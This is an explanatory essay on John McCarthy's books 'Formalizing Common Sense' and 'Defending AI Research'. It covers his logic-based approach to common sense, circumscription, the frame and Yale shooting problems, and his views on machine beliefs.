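# John McCarthy's collections "Formalizing Common Sense" (1990) and "Defending AI Research" (1996)

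## The two books and what they contain

John McCarthy (1927–2011) was an American mathematician and computer scientist who helped found artificial intelligence (AI). Two books collect his writing on the subject. *Formalizing Common Sense* (1990) contains technical papers on how to give a machine ordinary knowledge of the world. *Defending AI Research* (1996) contains essays and book reviews, most of them replies to people who doubted that AI could succeed or that anyone should attempt it.

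McCarthy took his doctorate at Princeton in 1951. Four years later, while teaching at Dartmouth College, he led the writing of a proposal for a summer workshop on machine intelligence. He named it "Artificial Intelligence" because he had to call it something, as Nilsson (2012) reports in *John McCarthy*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences. At MIT he created Lisp, which soon became the usual programming language of AI research, and was the first to suggest time-sharing, in which several people use one computer at once. He moved to Stanford in 1962 and set up its AI laboratory. He won the Turing Award in 1971, the Kyoto Prize in 1988 and the US National Medal of Science in 1990.

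### Sentences of logic and common sense

As a student, McCarthy had a different plan for machine intelligence, based on two interacting finite automata (abstract machines that step through a fixed set of states), one representing a brain and the other its surroundings. The mathematician John von Neumann encouraged him to write the idea up. Nilsson explains that McCarthy was dissatisfied with it because even a brain automaton that behaved intelligently would contain no explicit representation of what a person knows. He wanted the machine to contain that knowledge, and formal logic gave him a way to write it down.

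A sentence of formal logic is a statement in an artificial language with a fixed vocabulary and grammar. Names stand for things, and predicates stand for properties and relations. A few other symbols stand for "and", "not", "if … then", "every" and similar words. The rules of inference depend only on the form of the sentences, so a program can apply them by matching symbols.

Suppose that Ann drops her keys into her bag and takes the bag to the office. In logic the two facts might look like this:

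In(keys, bag)

At(bag, office)

To these one adds a piece of knowledge so obvious that nobody bothers to state it:

∀x ∀y ∀p (In(x, y) ∧ At(y, p) → At(x, p))

The rule means that for every x, y and p, if x is in y and y is at p, then x is at p. When x is the keys, y is the bag and p is the office, the "if" part of the rule matches the two facts. The program can now add At(keys, office) to its stock of sentences, although nobody entered that fact.

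McCarthy used "common sense" to mean drawing such conclusions unprompted. His 1958 conference paper, *Programs with Common Sense*, begins with the observation that programmers were already working on problems that demand high intelligence in people, while no program could yet do verbal reasoning simple enough for almost anyone. He defined a program as having common sense if it deduces for itself "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what it is told and what it already knows, a definition Akman (1995) quotes in *V. Lifschitz, ed., Formalizing Common Sense*, a review of the 1990 book. The word "immediate" excludes the long chains of reasoning in which mathematicians specialise. McCarthy set no threshold for "sufficiently wide".

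The keys example is also easier than it should be, because the program assumes that In(keys, bag), which was true when Ann dropped the keys in, was still true when she arrived. People make such assumptions all day and abandon them when they find evidence against them, such as a hole in the bag. McCarthy spent much of his career trying to get a logical system to do the same.

### *Formalizing Common Sense* (1990)

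Ablex of Norwood, New Jersey, published McCarthy's *Formalizing common sense* (vi + 256 pages) in 1990. Vladimir Lifschitz edited it and wrote the opening chapter, a survey of McCarthy's research in AI. Seventeen papers by McCarthy follow, one written with the computer scientist Patrick Hayes. They date from 1958 to the end of the 1980s, and three had previously existed only as informal Stanford memos. Lifschitz made small corrections and made the presentation more consistent. Akman found no errors worse than misprints, such as "casual" for "causal" on page 2.

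Lifschitz had helped McCarthy develop circumscription, a method for drawing conclusions that later facts may cancel. In their *Proposal for Research in the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Lifschitz (1989) requested $1,642,802 over three years to lay the scientific foundations for a database of common-sense knowledge that any AI system could use. *Formalizing Common Sense* appeared the following year, so Lifschitz's introduction describes a research programme that he and McCarthy were still pursuing.

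Seven of the seventeen papers set out that programme and its logical tools. The first, the 1958 paper, proposes an "advice taker", a program that people could improve by telling it facts. The chapter also reprints the discussion at the conference in Teddington, England, where the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said the paper belonged in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". The 1969 paper with Hayes introduces the situation calculus, a logical notation for states of the world and the actions that change them. A 1977 lecture lists kinds of everyday knowledge that nobody could yet represent adequately, such as simultaneous events and the properties of materials. Two papers, from 1980 and 1986, present circumscription. The last of the seven, a short statement on mathematical logic and AI, closes the book.

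The remaining paper in this group, the seventeenth chapter, is *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1986). It replaces the Turing Award lecture on generality that McCarthy gave in 1971 and never published because, he explained, he had been unable to put his thoughts into satisfactory written form. According to Akman, the paper describes two symptoms of the lack of generality in AI: a small addition to the idea behind a program often forces a complete rewrite, and nobody knows how to build a store of common-sense knowledge that any program could use.

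Another four papers deal with knowledge and belief. "Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines" is about when it is legitimate to say that a machine believes or wants something, and the second paper is McCarthy's 1983 retelling of it for the readers of *Psychology Today*. The other two are more technical. One addresses a puzzle from the philosophy of language, which is how Carol can know Alice's telephone number but not Bob's when the two numbers are the same. McCarthy treats "Alice's telephone number" and "Bob's telephone number" as two concepts that pick out one thing, so that a logical sentence can specify which concept Carol's knowledge involves. The last paper, one of the former memos, puts two riddles into logic. In the better known, three wise men must each work out the colour of a spot on his own forehead from what the others admit they do not know. To solve it, a program needs sentences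 about what each man knows and how that changes when he learns something. Akman found the axioms inventive but too specific to the two riddles.

Two papers are about language. In a 1976 memo, McCarthy took a newspaper story about a Mr. Hug's mishap in a freight elevator and listed questions that a program would have to answer to be credited with understanding it. He divided the task into three parts. A parser would translate the English into an artificial language free of English grammar, and a second component would extract the facts. The third part was to write down the general knowledge that the story leaves unstated and build a problem solver that could reason from it to the answers. The other paper, from 1975, proposes a common language that would let different companies' computers do business without clerks as intermediaries. McCarthy remarked on *John McCarthy's Home Page* that other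 people later reinvented its ideas for electronic commerce.

The remaining four papers are harder to place. One is the last of the memos, a 1982 report on colouring maps, which covers how to add instructions for an efficient search to a logical statement of a problem. Another is about expert systems, programs that give specialist advice. Its main case is MYCIN, which advised physicians on bacterial infections and did reasonably well as long as the physician supplied the common sense. The third is a message McCarthy wrote as president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, calling for more basic research. The fourth is a review of a government-commissioned report on AI.

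Lifschitz says in his survey that McCarthy had one concern throughout, which was to understand and model the ability people exercise when they use common sense. Akman agreed. Giunchiglia (1995) nearly did too in *Epistemological science of common sense*, a second review in the same issue of *Artificial Intelligence*, where he treats every paper as a contribution to one research project, the development of an advice taker. The two descriptions differ a little, since Lifschitz names a human ability to explain and Giunchiglia names a machine to build. Both fit the papers on logic, knowledge and story understanding very well. They fit the business language more loosely, because its purpose was to save clerical work. The paper on map colouring is also an outlier. Akman points out that it is the only one in which McCarthy deals with how a machine finds a solution efficiently, rather than whether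 the machine's sentences contain enough to imply one.

Some of the unity also comes from selection. The book leaves out Lisp, time-sharing and McCarthy's papers on proving programs correct. Lifschitz also omitted two papers on knowledge and common sense, though Akman thought that other chapters covered most of their contents. The selection served the theme well. Lifschitz's (2011) obituary in *Nature*, *John McCarthy (1927–2011)*, ran under a line describing McCarthy as the scientist "who set computers on the path to common sense".

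### *Defending AI Research* (1996)

The second collection, *Defending AI Research* (1996), is much shorter. CSLI Publications, the press of Stanford's Center for the Study of Language and Information, published it as number 49 of its lecture notes, with viii + 129 pages. Its nineteen pieces average under seven pages each, about half the length of the average chapter in *Formalizing Common Sense*.

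Eleven of the nineteen pieces deal with critics of AI or with writers who doubted its premises. Five of these review books on whether a machine could think at all. The philosophers John Haugeland, James Fetzer and Hubert Dreyfus wrote one each, and Dreyfus's book, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, continued his long-running criticism of AI. The other two books are *The Emperor's New Mind* and its sequel, *Shadows of the Mind*, by the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose. McCarthy wrote the earlier Penrose review, *Review of Penrose book for Bulletin AMS* (1989), for the American Mathematical Society.

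Three pieces are about the moral and cultural critics. Two are replies to Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had come to believe that computers ought not to do certain things. McCarthy called one of them "An Unreasonable Book" and the other a "sermon to physicists". The third is a review of Theodore Roszak's *The Cult of Information*. Two more pieces concern James Lighthill, a Cambridge hydrodynamicist who surveyed AI for the British government's research funders. The remaining critics were academics who studied AI from outside. In his *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence by Bloomfield*, McCarthy (1989) placed the book in a genre that examines a scientific field with the tools of the social sciences and humanities.

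The publisher's description of *Defending AI Research* fits these eleven pieces. According to it, McCarthy "staunchly defends the importance of Artificial Intelligence research against its attackers", and the book collects reviews of works about AI's future. The description fits the other eight pieces less well. Three of them stay close to computing but don't respond to any obvious enemy of AI. One reviews *The Fifth Generation*, a book on Japan's plans for intelligent computers by two enthusiasts, Pamela McCorduck and Edward Feigenbaum, who was McCarthy's colleague at Stanford. Another reviews *Cognitive Science and Concepts of Mind*, which is about theories of human and artificial intelligence. The third is a petition asking for the withdrawal of *Computing the Future*, a US National Research Council report on the future direction of computer science as a whole.

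The last five pieces are reviews of books on other subjects:

- *Before It's Too Late*, a scientist's case for nuclear energy
- *Weapons and Hope*, Freeman Dyson's book on nuclear weapons
- *Not in Our Genes*, an attack on sociobiology, the attempt to explain social behaviour by evolution
- *Mathematics: The Loss of Certainty*, Morris Kline's history of the foundations of mathematics
- *John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener*, a double biography of two mathematicians

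A quarter of the pieces in *Defending AI Research* are about something other than AI. The books they review, like Weizenbaum's and Roszak's, raise the question of how far people should trust science and technology, on which McCarthy had strong views. Nilsson describes him arguing with environmentalists about nuclear power and population, and enjoying provoking anyone he suspected of being lukewarm about progress. McCarthy wrote on his home page that many people, "including many scientists", wrongly thought that human progress could not continue in its present form. He devoted part of the site to the ideology he thought had grown up around this mistake. The collection makes more sense as a defence of science and technology in general, with AI as the case he knew best.

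### The review that appears in both books

One text, McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, appears in both collections. It reviews Lighthill's harsh 1973 survey, which was meant to help Britain's Science Research Council decide which AI projects to support. The review is the fourth chapter of *Formalizing Common Sense* and the third piece in *Defending AI Research*, where a sequel, "Lessons from the Lighthill Flap", comes directly after it.

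McCarthy's review of the Lighthill report fits in either book because it defends AI by explaining the field's purpose. His main complaint is that Lighthill overlooked AI's own scientific aim, which is to study information and problem solving independently of applications and of how brains work. The technical papers try to carry out that aim. McCarthy adds that much AI research goes into finding ways to represent knowledge of the world in a program, which is also a description of his own work.

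McCarthy spends most of the review on what AI researchers do and what their programs had achieved by 1973, so Akman makes the chapter sound more political than it is when he reads it as an exercise in separating ideological propositions from scientific ones. McCarthy then criticizes his own colleagues. He accuses them of a "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone makes a computer do a new thing and publishes the fact without identifying the mechanism that made it possible. He repeated the complaint in the 1980s, in his presidential message on basic research. He therefore held AI researchers to the same standard he used against Lighthill.

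In a draft note on common sense, McCarthy (1988) compared the slow progress of AI with that of genetics, which took a hundred years to get from Mendel to the genetic code for proteins. He wrote that he made such comparisons only because he was about to criticise expert systems, AI research seemed to be subject to "ideologically motivated attack", and he did not want anyone to say "Even McCarthy is ready to give up on AI".

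## The case for putting common sense into logic

McCarthy's case for logic starts with what a program can learn. By 1958 Arthur Samuel's checkers program was improving with practice by adjusting the weights it gave to features of a position and by changing its play in positions from which it had lost before. McCarthy observed that neither method could teach the program the principle of the opposition, a piece of checkers strategy, because the program had no simple way to represent such an abstract idea. He concluded that a program cannot learn something that people cannot tell it.

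Programmers instruct computers with commands, which the machine carries out in order. People mostly give each other facts and leave the listener to work out what to do. McCarthy granted that commands run faster. But a listener can combine facts with what they already know and draw conclusions that the speaker need not spell out. The order of the facts hardly matters, so the speaker can easily add more later, and the speaker needs to know very little about the listener's state of mind. McCarthy intended people to improve the advice taker by giving it facts, without knowing anything about its code.

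### The advice taker goes to the airport

McCarthy illustrates the advice taker with a trip to the airport. The program's facts use "at" to relate a thing or a place to a larger place, so at(I, desk) records that the traveller is at the desk. Four more facts of this form record that the desk and the car are at home, and that home and the airport are in the same county.

The program's memory also contains the facts that home is walkable, that the county is drivable, and that whatever is at a place is also at any larger place around it. It begins with one sentence on its main list, want(at(I, airport)), and has to collect the rest:

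1. It looks for facts filed under that exact goal and finds none.
2. It looks under want(at(I, x)), the goal of getting anywhere, and finds the rules about walking and driving. An instruction there makes it run a routine that reports where the traveller is.
3. It looks under want(x), the goal of achieving anything at all, and finds rules about how actions lead to results.
4. It works upward from the desk and the airport to a place that contains both, picking up the remaining facts on the way.

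The program now has 17 premises and can start the deduction. The traveller can walk from the desk to the car, because both are at home, which is walkable. From there the traveller can drive to the airport, because home and the airport are both in the county, which is drivable. A general rule joins the walk and the drive into one plan. The last rule turns the first step of a plan that achieves a goal into a command, so the program deduces do(go(desk, car, walking)) and carries it out.

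Bar-Hillel, in *Discussion of the Paper*, thought this left out the hard part, which was picking out the few facts that matter from the millions in a machine's memory. He did not believe any program could do so for every problem. He also denied that the conclusion followed, because a taxi might be cheaper, the traveller might cancel the flight, and the premises did not mention the time.

McCarthy replied that he had meant the example as a way to think about the reasoning, not as a practical travel planner. He said that the conceptual difficulties already arose at this small scale, and that solving them would make it easy to add complexity. He was much too optimistic about that. The taxi objection is especially serious. If news of a cheap taxi can overturn the plan, then the plan was never a deduction from the facts, because a valid deduction stays valid whatever else one learns. McCarthy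 spent most of his later technical work trying to deal with this problem.

### Situations and the frame problem

McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wrote *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* partly in answer to Bar-Hillel, who had complained of unstated philosophical assumptions. They divided intelligence into an epistemological part, which is a representation of the world from which the solutions to problems follow, and a heuristic part, which is the mechanism that finds a solution and decides what to do. Most AI research had gone into the heuristic part, so they worked on the epistemological part. To separate the two, they imagined a "Missouri program", whose motto was "Show me". It would check the steps of a proof supplied by a person, rather than search for a proof itself, and act once it had verified them.

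A representation is epistemologically adequate if a person or machine can use it in practice to express the facts they have. A description of the world as a collection of particles may be true, but nobody can use it to record that John is at home. McCarthy and Hayes also tentatively called a representation heuristically adequate if its language can express the reasoning that goes into solving a problem. Akman and others use the term more loosely, to mean that a machine can find the solution efficiently.

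The situation calculus was their candidate for an epistemologically adequate notation. A situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can describe one in full, so a program stores only some facts about it. A fluent is anything whose value depends on the situation, such as whether it is raining in a certain place. The keys in Ann's bag would now need a third term, in(keys, bag, s), to show which situation s the fact belongs to. Actions lead from one situation to another, and result(p, a, s) stands for the situation that results when person p does action a in situation s. Their rule about safes, simplified to a single safe and the key that fits it, looks like this:

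at(p, safe, s) ∧ has(p, key, s) → open(safe, result(p, unlock, s))

If p is at the safe and has the key in situation s, then the safe is open in the situation that results when p unlocks it. Situations can be hypothetical. A program can reason about what would happen if Mr. Smith sold his car for $250 and conclude from this that he should not sell it.

McCarthy and Hayes then considered a telephone call in which a person looks up a number in the phone book, dials it and gets into conversation. They wrote down seven premises, among them that the caller has a telephone and that the other person is at home, and found that the conversation did not follow. The premises did not imply that the caller still had the telephone after consulting the phone book, or that the other person was still at home. They could add a premise for each of these, but with n actions and m fluents they might need mn such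 premises, a difficulty known as the frame problem. A modest program with 100 actions and 1,000 fluents could require 100,000 statements about what actions do not change.

McCarthy and Hayes also listed seven ways the call could go wrong, including a torn-out page and a number that someone had inked over, and said the list could go on indefinitely. They suggested an operator meaning "normally", but warned that the idea might prove useless.

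### Circumscription

Ordinary logic cannot express "normally" just by adding more sentences, because it is monotonic, meaning that a proof remains a proof when premises are added. McCarthy illustrated the problem in *Circumscription* with an old puzzle about three missionaries and three cannibals who must cross a river in a boat that seats two. Someone hears the puzzle and proposes walking upstream and crossing by a bridge. The puzzle neither mentions a bridge nor rules one out. If the person posing the puzzle excludes bridges, the next proposal is a helicopter, and then a winged horse. Told the real solution, the same listener objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it.

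People assume without discussion that there is no bridge and no monster. Circumscription turns this assumption into a formula. Let A(P) be everything the program has been given, including whatever it contains about a property P. To circumscribe P is to assert:

A(P) ∧ ¬∃p (A(p) ∧ p < P)

Here p < P means that everything with property p also has property P, but not the other way round. The formula means that A(P) holds and that no strictly smaller predicate p satisfies A(p), so only the things that must have the property have it. In the river puzzle, P would be the property of preventing the use of the boat.

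Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the field who distrusted logic, supplied the standard example. In his 1982 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence he argued again that logic, including the nonmonotonic kind, was unsuitable for common sense, and McCarthy took up his case of birds that can or cannot fly in a draft called *A Bird Can Fly* (1982). A simplified version needs three sentences, with Ab standing for "abnormal":

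∀x (Bird(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → Flies(x))

∀x (Penguin(x) → Bird(x) ∧ ¬Flies(x))

Bird(Tweety)

Deduction alone does not settle whether Tweety flies, since Tweety might be abnormal. So one circumscribes Ab, and allows Flies and Penguin to vary while the program looks for the smallest possible set of abnormal things:

A(Ab, Flies, Penguin) ∧ ¬∃p ∃f ∃q (A(p, f, q) ∧ p < Ab)

That set can be empty. If all birds fly and there are no penguins, the three sentences are true and nothing is abnormal. The circumscribed theory therefore implies that Tweety is normal and, by the first sentence, that Tweety flies.

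If we add Penguin(Tweety), the second sentence implies that Tweety does not fly, and the first implies that a bird that does not fly is abnormal. The smallest possible set of abnormal things now contains only Tweety. The one new fact replaces the conclusion that Tweety flies with its opposite, while every earlier sentence remains in the database.

The conclusions depend heavily on which predicates may vary. If Flies were fixed, a world in which Tweety does not fly would count as minimal, because Tweety must be abnormal there and Flies could not change to make Tweety normal. The program could then conclude nothing about whether Tweety flies. Fixing Penguin causes the same problem, since Tweety might be a penguin. McCarthy (1984) explained in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* that Bird stays fixed because one normally decides what is a bird before deciding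 what flies. His axioms treat birds as exceptions to the rule that objects do not fly. When he also let "bird" and the species names vary, and mentioned no particular bird, minimizing abnormality led to the conclusion that there are no birds.

Even the simplified version has the odd side effect of implying that there are no penguins until somebody mentions one. McCarthy's version also divides abnormality into aspects, so that a bird with abnormal wings can still have normal feathers. A further aspect allows for a penguin that does fly for some unforeseen reason. He had no settled way for a program to decide what to circumscribe. He proposed keeping the instructions in a separate "policy" database, but called this idea "somewhat unsatisfactory".

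The obvious alternative is to use probability and treat bridges and flightless birds as unlikely. McCarthy answered that people usually lack the numbers, and that they settle on the ordinary interpretation of the river puzzle before they think of sea monsters. People cannot assign a probability to a possibility they have not thought of. He accepted that circumscription does not weigh evidence, and recommended it where the facts allow a snap decision.

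### Mr. Hug and the cholera patient

Readers make the same kind of assumption all the time. McCarthy's *An Example for Natural Language Understanding and the AI Problems It Raises* discusses a *New York Times* report about John J. Hug, a 61-year-old furniture salesman in Brooklyn. Robbers dissatisfied with the $1,200 they had taken from him pushed him down an elevator shaft and tried to crush him with the elevator car. Buffer springs stopped it about 12 inches above him. A porter heard his cries half an hour later.

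McCarthy listed 22 questions about the story, including who had the money at the end, whether Mr. Hug wanted to be crushed, and what would have happened without the springs. Another question is what the porter said to the robbers, and the right answer is nothing, because they had left. Some questions should be answered with "I don't know", since the story does not give the robbers' names. McCarthy also described an easier test for the stored facts alone, which they would pass if a person could derive the answers from them with a proof checker.

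Several answers do not follow from the report by deduction. A reader knows that nobody else was in the store during the attack, yet adding a silent fourth robber would not contradict the report. McCarthy's solution was a "minimal completion" of the story, which adds the assumption that the only people present were those the story requires. This is recognisably the same idea as circumscription, which he published four years later. In a 1996 note on the 1976 memo, McCarthy judged that nobody had solved the problems or even substantially reformulated them.

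Mr. Hug's story is a test that no program of the time could attempt. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) discussed a program that was already useful, MYCIN, which gave advice on bacterial infections. MYCIN scored better than medical students and practising physicians and about as well as specialists. But if a user told it that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend only two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of the untreated diarrhoea long before then.

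MYCIN had rules about bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but no concept of death, doctors or hospitals. It never compared two patients, so it would have been hard to make it learn from its cases. When a user named a newly discovered bacterium, it replied "unrecognized response". McCarthy added in *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the lecture, that a program whose only action is to give advice would need some information about the doctor to predict the effects of its advice.

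The cholera case shows a real danger, but it does not prove that MYCIN needed common sense of its own, because a physician would treat the diarrhoea anyway. In the discussion printed with *Common Sense Reasoning*, the last part of the lecture, McCarthy conceded that it was unclear whether MYCIN needed common sense and that chess programs did without it entirely. His stronger claim was about programs that have to act when nobody is there to supply what they lack.

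### The reviewers and the Yale shooting problem

The reviewers of *Formalizing Common Sense* were sympathetic. Akman thought only Minsky could write as well as McCarthy, and he advised readers to think about common sense for a month before opening the book, so that they would have their own ideas first. He had reservations about how much McCarthy left undone. The paper on generality devotes about a page to contexts, the circumstances in which a sentence is true. Akman found its proposals about them too terse, and McCarthy himself called them "unpleasantly vague". Akman also doubted that anyone could easily justify a set of axioms for the everyday physical world. V. W. Marek had already reviewed the collection in the *SIGART Bulletin* in 1993. Giunchiglia considered the advice-taker project's achievements, strengths and limitations, and what remained to be done.

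A more damaging criticism had appeared before the book did. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested whether circumscription solved the frame problem, as McCarthy had proposed. His rule was that facts persist unless something abnormal happens to them:

T(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, e, s) → T(f, result(e, s))

If fact f is true in situation s, and event e does nothing abnormal to it, then f is still true after e. Hanks and McDermott, who were at Yale, applied this rule to a short story in which a person is alive and somebody loads a gun, waits, and shoots the person. Shooting with a loaded gun kills, so it is abnormal with respect to staying alive. Waiting has no stated effect on anything.

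Anyone can see that the person dies. Circumscription allows that outcome, but it allows another as well:

| | Expected outcome | Rival outcome |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun unloaded |
| After shooting | dead | alive |
| The one abnormality | shooting ends a life | waiting unloads the gun |

Each outcome contains exactly one abnormality, and neither set of abnormalities is a subset of the other, so both are minimal. The program can conclude only that the person is dead or alive. Hanks and McDermott got the same result from two rival nonmonotonic logics, one of which McDermott had helped to invent. Their paper won a prize at the 1986 AAAI conference, and they published a revised version, *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection*, in 1987.

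Two researchers had already proposed repairs. Yoav Shoham preferred outcomes in which abnormal things happen as late as possible, which rules out the gun unloading itself. Lifschitz devised a form of circumscription that could express such a preference. Hanks and McDermott replied that the preference for late abnormalities was now producing the conclusions by itself. They argued that researchers first decided which conclusions they wanted and then looked for an axiom that yielded them, so the axioms ended up as "hopefully harmless decorations to the actual theory".

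Baker and Ginsberg (1989), in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, offered their own solution, though there were already so many that they wondered what another could contribute. They proposed that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on the history that led to it. The replies showed that logic can handle the shooting, but they did not restore the original hope for circumscription, which was that one simple principle, added to any set of facts, would pick out the conclusions a sensible person would draw.

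In "A Critique of Pure Reason", also from 1987, McDermott gave up on the wider programme, to which he had contributed for years. Its supporters wanted to write down in logic what people know before writing the programs that would use it. McDermott argued that this order makes sense only if a large part of thinking is deduction, which he no longer believed. His objection is more fundamental than the shooting problem because better axioms cannot answer it.

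### How the bet has fared

McCarthy and Hayes had called machines that manipulate facts the "best bet" for building and understanding intelligence. They also acknowledged the risks that people might be wrong to think they reason with facts, and that something might behave intelligently without being organised that way.

Large language models have made that second risk real. They answer everyday questions, including many of the kind McCarthy asked about Mr. Hug, and nobody wrote axioms about elevators or robbers for them. They acquire most of this ability by learning to predict the next piece of a text. McCarthy and Hayes had considered sequence prediction in 1969 and rejected it. They pointed out that a person who correctly predicts the course of a football game predicts that one team is getting tired and will start to fumble, not each flicker of light and shadow. A machine that received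 experience as a raw sequence would first have to find a way to describe it in such terms, which they thought was harder than the prediction itself. Text largely avoids this difficulty because its writers had already described the world in terms such as tired teams and fumbles.

Logic has done best in work where exceptions are rare or where someone has ruled them out in advance. Proof assistants such as Lean check mathematical arguments step by step, much as the Missouri program would have done, and mathematicians and AI systems now write proofs for them. Many planning programs list the facts that each action makes true or false and assume that everything else stays the same. McCarthy and Hayes had suggested something similar as one possible solution to the frame problem. In both fields, a person or another program has usually decided what is relevant, the step Bar-Hillel had called decisive,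 before the reasoning begins.

Language models also come close to what McCarthy wanted from the advice taker. A user who knows nothing about a model's code can tell it in plain English that Tweety is a penguin, and it will usually stop assuming that Tweety flies. But the model lacks the list of premises that the advice taker would have had, which someone could inspect to find out why it changed its answer. McCarthy and Hayes saw a related danger in evolving intelligent programs by mutation and selection. They thought the method might work, but that a program whose designer did not understand its intelligence "might get out of control".

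## Whether machines can have beliefs and understanding

A program like the advice taker stores sentences and acts on what it infers from them, so it seems natural to say that it believes those sentences. McCarthy thought people could also ascribe beliefs to machines that store no sentences, even a thermostat. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he wrote that saying a machine believes or wants something is legitimate if the statement conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand the machine, predict its behaviour or repair it.

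McCarthy also held that a machine could have some mental qualities without having others. It could have beliefs, for example, without emotions, a sense of humour or beliefs about its own beliefs. He said he would not try to answer people who insist that a machine has no mental qualities unless it also meets some further requirement.

### The thermostat

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the chosen temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise does nothing. He ascribed to it one goal, that the room should be OK, and three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. He ascribed to it no opinion about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo. He also said that it does not understand the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" is part of our language and not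 the thermostat's.

McCarthy admitted that a thermostat can be explained without ascribing beliefs to it, and said he had chosen the example partly to provoke people who considered talk of machine beliefs sloppy. Such talk is more helpful when a machine is complicated or its workings are hidden. For example, when the upstairs of his house got too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat had a mistaken belief about the water. In fact, a controller had been trying to shut off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck.

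The same goes for large programs. If a time-sharing system won't run someone's program, the system may believe that the user has just had a turn or has used up a quota. A technician can test these guesses while knowing surprisingly little about the code. The technician would still need them even with a complete listing, because the program's state at a given moment is hard to observe and a full simulation might be a billion times too slow.

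McCarthy retold the argument for general readers in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983). His best example is the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that a control left on a cold window sill will "think" the entire room is cold and overheat the bed. McCarthy thought the manufacturer could have left off the quotation marks. But he had no patience with someone who says "This terminal hates me!" and bashes it. He considered a mental word justified when it conveyed something that would be harder to convey any other way.

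### Two ways to define a mental quality

McCarthy blamed much of the difficulty of defining mental words on philosophers' methods of definition, and he proposed two new ones. He called one of them definition relative to an approximate theory. Some concepts have a precise meaning only within a simplified picture of the world. Suppose one ski instructor says that a student would not have fallen if he had bent his knees, and another blames how the student distributed his weight. After watching a film of the fall, they agree that the first was right. They can agree because they share a theory of skiing in which one can change the bend of the knees and keep everything else the same.

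McCarthy also gave a numerical version. Let u = f(x, y, z), where f(1, 1, 1) = 3 and f(2, 1, 1) = 5. If x, y and z are all 1, then within the theory it is true that u would be 5 if x were 2. In the real world, a change in x might also change y, and then u might not be 5.

McCarthy used the beliefs ascribed to a machine to define a free action. Suppose a machine does X because it believes "I should do X now". The action was free if changing only that belief to "I shouldn't do X now" would have stopped the machine from doing X. By this definition, a machine can act freely even though its program determines every step. People can still argue about whether to accept the theory that ascribes the beliefs.

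The other method, second-order structural definition, is for belief itself. Let B(s, p) mean that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. For a machine whose structure we know, we can write out B by hand, as McCarthy did for the thermostat. He thought it impossible to write one such definition that would work for every machine. Instead he proposed a test for judging any B that somebody suggests:

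β(W, M, B)

This formula means that B is a good account of the beliefs of machine M in world W. The definition is second-order because β applies to the predicate B, and not just to individual things. A good account can include false beliefs. McCarthy's criteria, which he admitted were vague, include these:

- The beliefs are reasonably consistent and include some of their own obvious consequences.
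- They change at a moderate pace, through inference, observation or communication.
- The machine does what it believes will achieve its goals.
- The account ascribes no more beliefs than it needs to explain what the machine does.

A thermostat meets McCarthy's criteria for having beliefs fairly well. Its beliefs come from observation, don't conflict and lead to actions that serve its goal, though it does no reasoning. McCarthy ascribes no beliefs to a stone, because they wouldn't help explain anything it does.

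Two very different accounts might still pass the test equally well. McCarthy doubted this would happen often, and compared the problem to breaking a cipher. A codebreaker can't prove that a solution is unique, but almost never finds a second one unless the message is very short. A thermostat is like a very short message, because it is so simple that more than one account can fit it. McCarthy described a rival account, in which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and he said it was not clear which account was better.

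### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle said his favourite exaggerated claim about computers was McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs. In a passage from *Minds, Brains, and Science*, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), Searle recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy listed three, and Searle professed to admire his courage.

There is a serious objection to saying that a thermostat has beliefs. A person who believes that a room is too cold knows what cold is and can think about it in other ways. If a strip of metal that bends with the temperature also has beliefs, then belief requires so little that a computer's beliefs are almost no evidence that it has a mind.

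In his review of Penrose's *The Emperor's New Mind*, McCarthy (1990) defended ascribing beliefs to thermostats by comparing them to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody needs numbers to study an empty set or a set with one member, but the number system is simpler with 0 and 1 in it. Similarly, a general theory of belief is simpler if it covers trivial cases such as thermostats. But he thought it was hard to ascribe any beliefs to a car, although a car is more complex than a thermostat.

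That is a good defence of belief as a term in a theory that predicts behaviour, but it doesn't settle whether the beliefs mean anything to the machine, which was Searle's concern.

Searle makes the same point about conversation in his best-known argument, the Chinese room. A man in a room who knows no Chinese uses a book of rules to turn the Chinese sentences he receives into Chinese replies. His replies are so good that the person outside takes him for an intelligent Chinese speaker, yet he understands none of the conversation. A computer also just follows rules, so Searle concluded that it cannot understand either.

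McCarthy replied to Searle that the program in the rule book knows Chinese, and the man is only the hardware running it. One computer can run many programs with different abilities, so it is misleading to credit the computer with what a particular program can do. If the man memorised the rules, we would have to distinguish his own personality from the Chinese one he was running. We rarely need to make this distinction because a human body ordinarily supports only one personality.

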